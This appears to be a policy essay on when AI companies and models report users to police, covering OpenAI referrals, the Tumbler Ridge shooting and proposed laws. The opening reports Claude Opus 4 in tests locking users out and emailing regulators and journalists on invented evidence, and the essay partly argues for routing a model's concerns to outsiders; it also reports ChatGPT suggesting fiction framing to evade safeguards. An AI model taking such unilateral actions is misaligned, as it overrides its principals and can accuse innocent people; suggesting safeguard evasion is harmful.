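A model with access to email could bypass the company's staff. Anthropic found something close to this in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release. The testers placed the model in a made-up workplace where people were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it to act boldly or take the initiative. Under those conditions, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the authorities. In one test, it found evidence that the fictional drug company it worked for planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

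Anthropic said that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and that such intervention might be appropriate in principle. But it warned that a model could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. In the tests, the evidence was invented, so the emails accused people of crimes that had never happened. Anyone could likewise use forged documents to get a rival investigated. Locking people out of their computers also goes beyond non-forcible measures.

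Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report anyone on their own initiative. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic accepts there that a model could in principle be right to expose severe wrongdoing to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, however, it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object and refuse to go on. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, bars models from adopting goals of their own, such as enforcing law or morality by whistleblowing.

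These rules make sense when a user is behind the plot, because the company can report it. They are harder to defend when the company is the wrongdoer, because the model may then complain only to the company it is complaining about. It would probably be best to let people outside the company receive a model's concerns, and have a human check them before anyone acts.

### When the company tells the police

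OpenAI first said in August 2025 that its human reviewers might refer a case to the police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company did not refer users who were only at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy. Al-Sibai reported that many users were furious to learn that the company was scanning their conversations at all.

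Under its April 2026 policy, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The policy does not require a user to have named a target, a weapon and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

Anthropic has published less about when it would report a violent user. When police or other government bodies request user data, it provides the data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes that an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death and that the data may avert it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* describes a clause that lets the company share consumers' conversations with the police unprompted, on its own good-faith belief and without a court order. The clause excludes business accounts. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic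 Usage Policy* quotes a firmer commitment to report child sexual abuse material and attempts to entice children.

A case from Florida shows what a timely report can do. In March 2026 a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst began telling ChatGPT about a break-up. His messages turned to rape, murder and suicide, and he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Officers went to check on the woman, who was 21. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was so afraid of him, and had saved many of the threatening messages he had sent her since.

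Police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written death threats and unlawful use of a phone, and the court gave him eight years' probation without a formal conviction, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a report by USA Today. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her. But the company's report gave officers a reason to visit her, and she had evidence of crimes he had already committed, so the case against him did not depend on guessing what his chats meant.

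OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It also didn't break down the referrals (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), so it is impossible to tell how many resembled the Florida case.

### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

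On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company banned the account and told nobody, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example when police arrive unannounced.

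The Wall Street Journal, relying on anonymous sources, reported that she had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to call the police (summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*). The government of British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that the reviewers recommended reporting her and managers refused.

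The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and OpenAI found her second account only after the police had released her name. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and suggested presenting violent questions as fiction to get round its safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources, so these claims are less certain than the facts OpenAI has admitted.

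O'Leary wrote that under its current rules OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also dated the work on more flexible criteria to "several months" before her letter, which seems to put it before the shooting. If so, the company might have caught the case in time by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. That precaution would take little work, because reviewers have already read those conversations once.

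It's less clear that a report would have saved anyone. Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Diario Las Américas' *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion article against compulsory reporting, adds that police had once removed guns from the house and returned them to their lawful owner. The shotgun used at the home was unregistered, and police don't know where the main gun used at the school came from. The article treats this as a reason to stop blaming the company. But officers who knew about the visits and learned that she was describing shootings to a chatbot might have searched the house again. The Southport Inquiry criticised English agencies for a similar failure to share information.

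### What changed afterwards

In the letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. On 30 October the company announced further limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks. It is also working on stricter limits on information that could be misused, for anyone it thinks is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. In November Brian Fishman, who leads its policy on strategic risks, told the Southport Inquiry that the referral process had improved, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

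Families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors added 30 in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued later that month. The province wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding, including a new school, and wants a court to order changes in how the company detects and reports dangerous conversations.

The suits raise the question in *Tarasoff* again. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that on 18 November the company told a federal court in California that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists. It has good reasons for this position. A therapist has training, a licence and a few dozen patients, and the law professor Bryan Choi, quoted by TechCentral.ie, says a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" on which the duty depends. The comparison is stronger for the few cases that the company's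 own staff have read and discussed, because they then know something specific about one person, as Poddar's psychologist did.

Canada's government has proposed Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot operators to reduce harmful outputs and build in ways of responding to a crisis. The commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, and companies that broke the rules would face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a compulsory threshold for contacting the police instead. At the end of September Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety,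 Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant this bill or another.

### Lives saved and people wrongly reported

Suppose that one in 50 of OpenAI's referrals to the police prevents a killing. In a quarter with 200 referrals, that would save four lives, and the police would investigate 196 users who would not have killed anyone. Saving four lives would probably justify the visits, provided that the police only talk to the user, check on the likely victim and leave.

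An arrest or a forced hospital stay would change the balance. Some of the 196 will be mentally ill, and a visit from armed officers can seriously harm them.

The prospect of being reported also affects users the company never reports. The article in Diario Las Américas argues that people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, including thoughts of revenge they will never act on, and that a teenager writing a scene with a shooting may type the same sentences as a killer making plans. If users expect to be reported, some will stop writing such things, and a crisis line might have helped a few of them.

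Some evidence suggests that this can lead to more deaths. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated that compulsory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have avoided therapy, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, as Justice Clark feared. This is a single study of a different profession, and states that adopt such laws may differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces deaths.

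Companies can also report users without the checks that bind the police. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires American police to have a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a user's chats, except in an emergency, and the company normally tells the user first. In the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to only one. When the company volunteers a report, no judge examines its reasons, and the rule about notice doesn't apply because it covers only government demands. A user who doesn't know about a report can't appeal against it, as he could against a ban.

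Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. TechCentral.ie reports a warning from the law professor Chinmayi Sharma that biased training data could lead monitoring software to flag minority groups more often. Harcourt's ratchet could then make police records seem to confirm the bias.

A legislature could make reporting compulsory, but in the United States that might weaken the cases it was meant to help. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so prosecutors can generally use what a company finds on its own initiative. If a law required companies to scan every conversation, courts might treat the scans as warrantless government searches. This is one reason American law requires companies to report the child abuse images they find but not to look for them. Canada faces a similar question. The Charter Statement in Department of Justice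 Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which explains the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

*Between 988 and 911*, a policy report named after the American crisis and emergency numbers, proposes a middle course. Companies would have to publish and follow a policy on violent users, but would have no general duty to monitor. People would review each case before a referral, and would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats. The company could use its judgement about worrying conversations that are not clearly illegal, and 988 might help users in a crisis. This would protect most users well, but it might have changed nothing at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI judged that the danger was not imminent and chose not to report it.

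A company could handle that middle group better by consulting an independent panel with clinical and police experience before it closes a case. The panel could read the few dozen hardest conversations, without the users' names, and recommend a report, a message to the user or no action. The company would lose some control, but it would no longer have to weigh a stranger's life against its own reputation for privacy.

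OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. If police forces told the company what they found after each referral, the reports could show how many referrals led to a weapon, a frightened victim or a charge, and how many turned out to involve only someone writing a novel. Without those figures, neither the company nor its critics can tell whether 200 referrals in a quarter is too many or too few.
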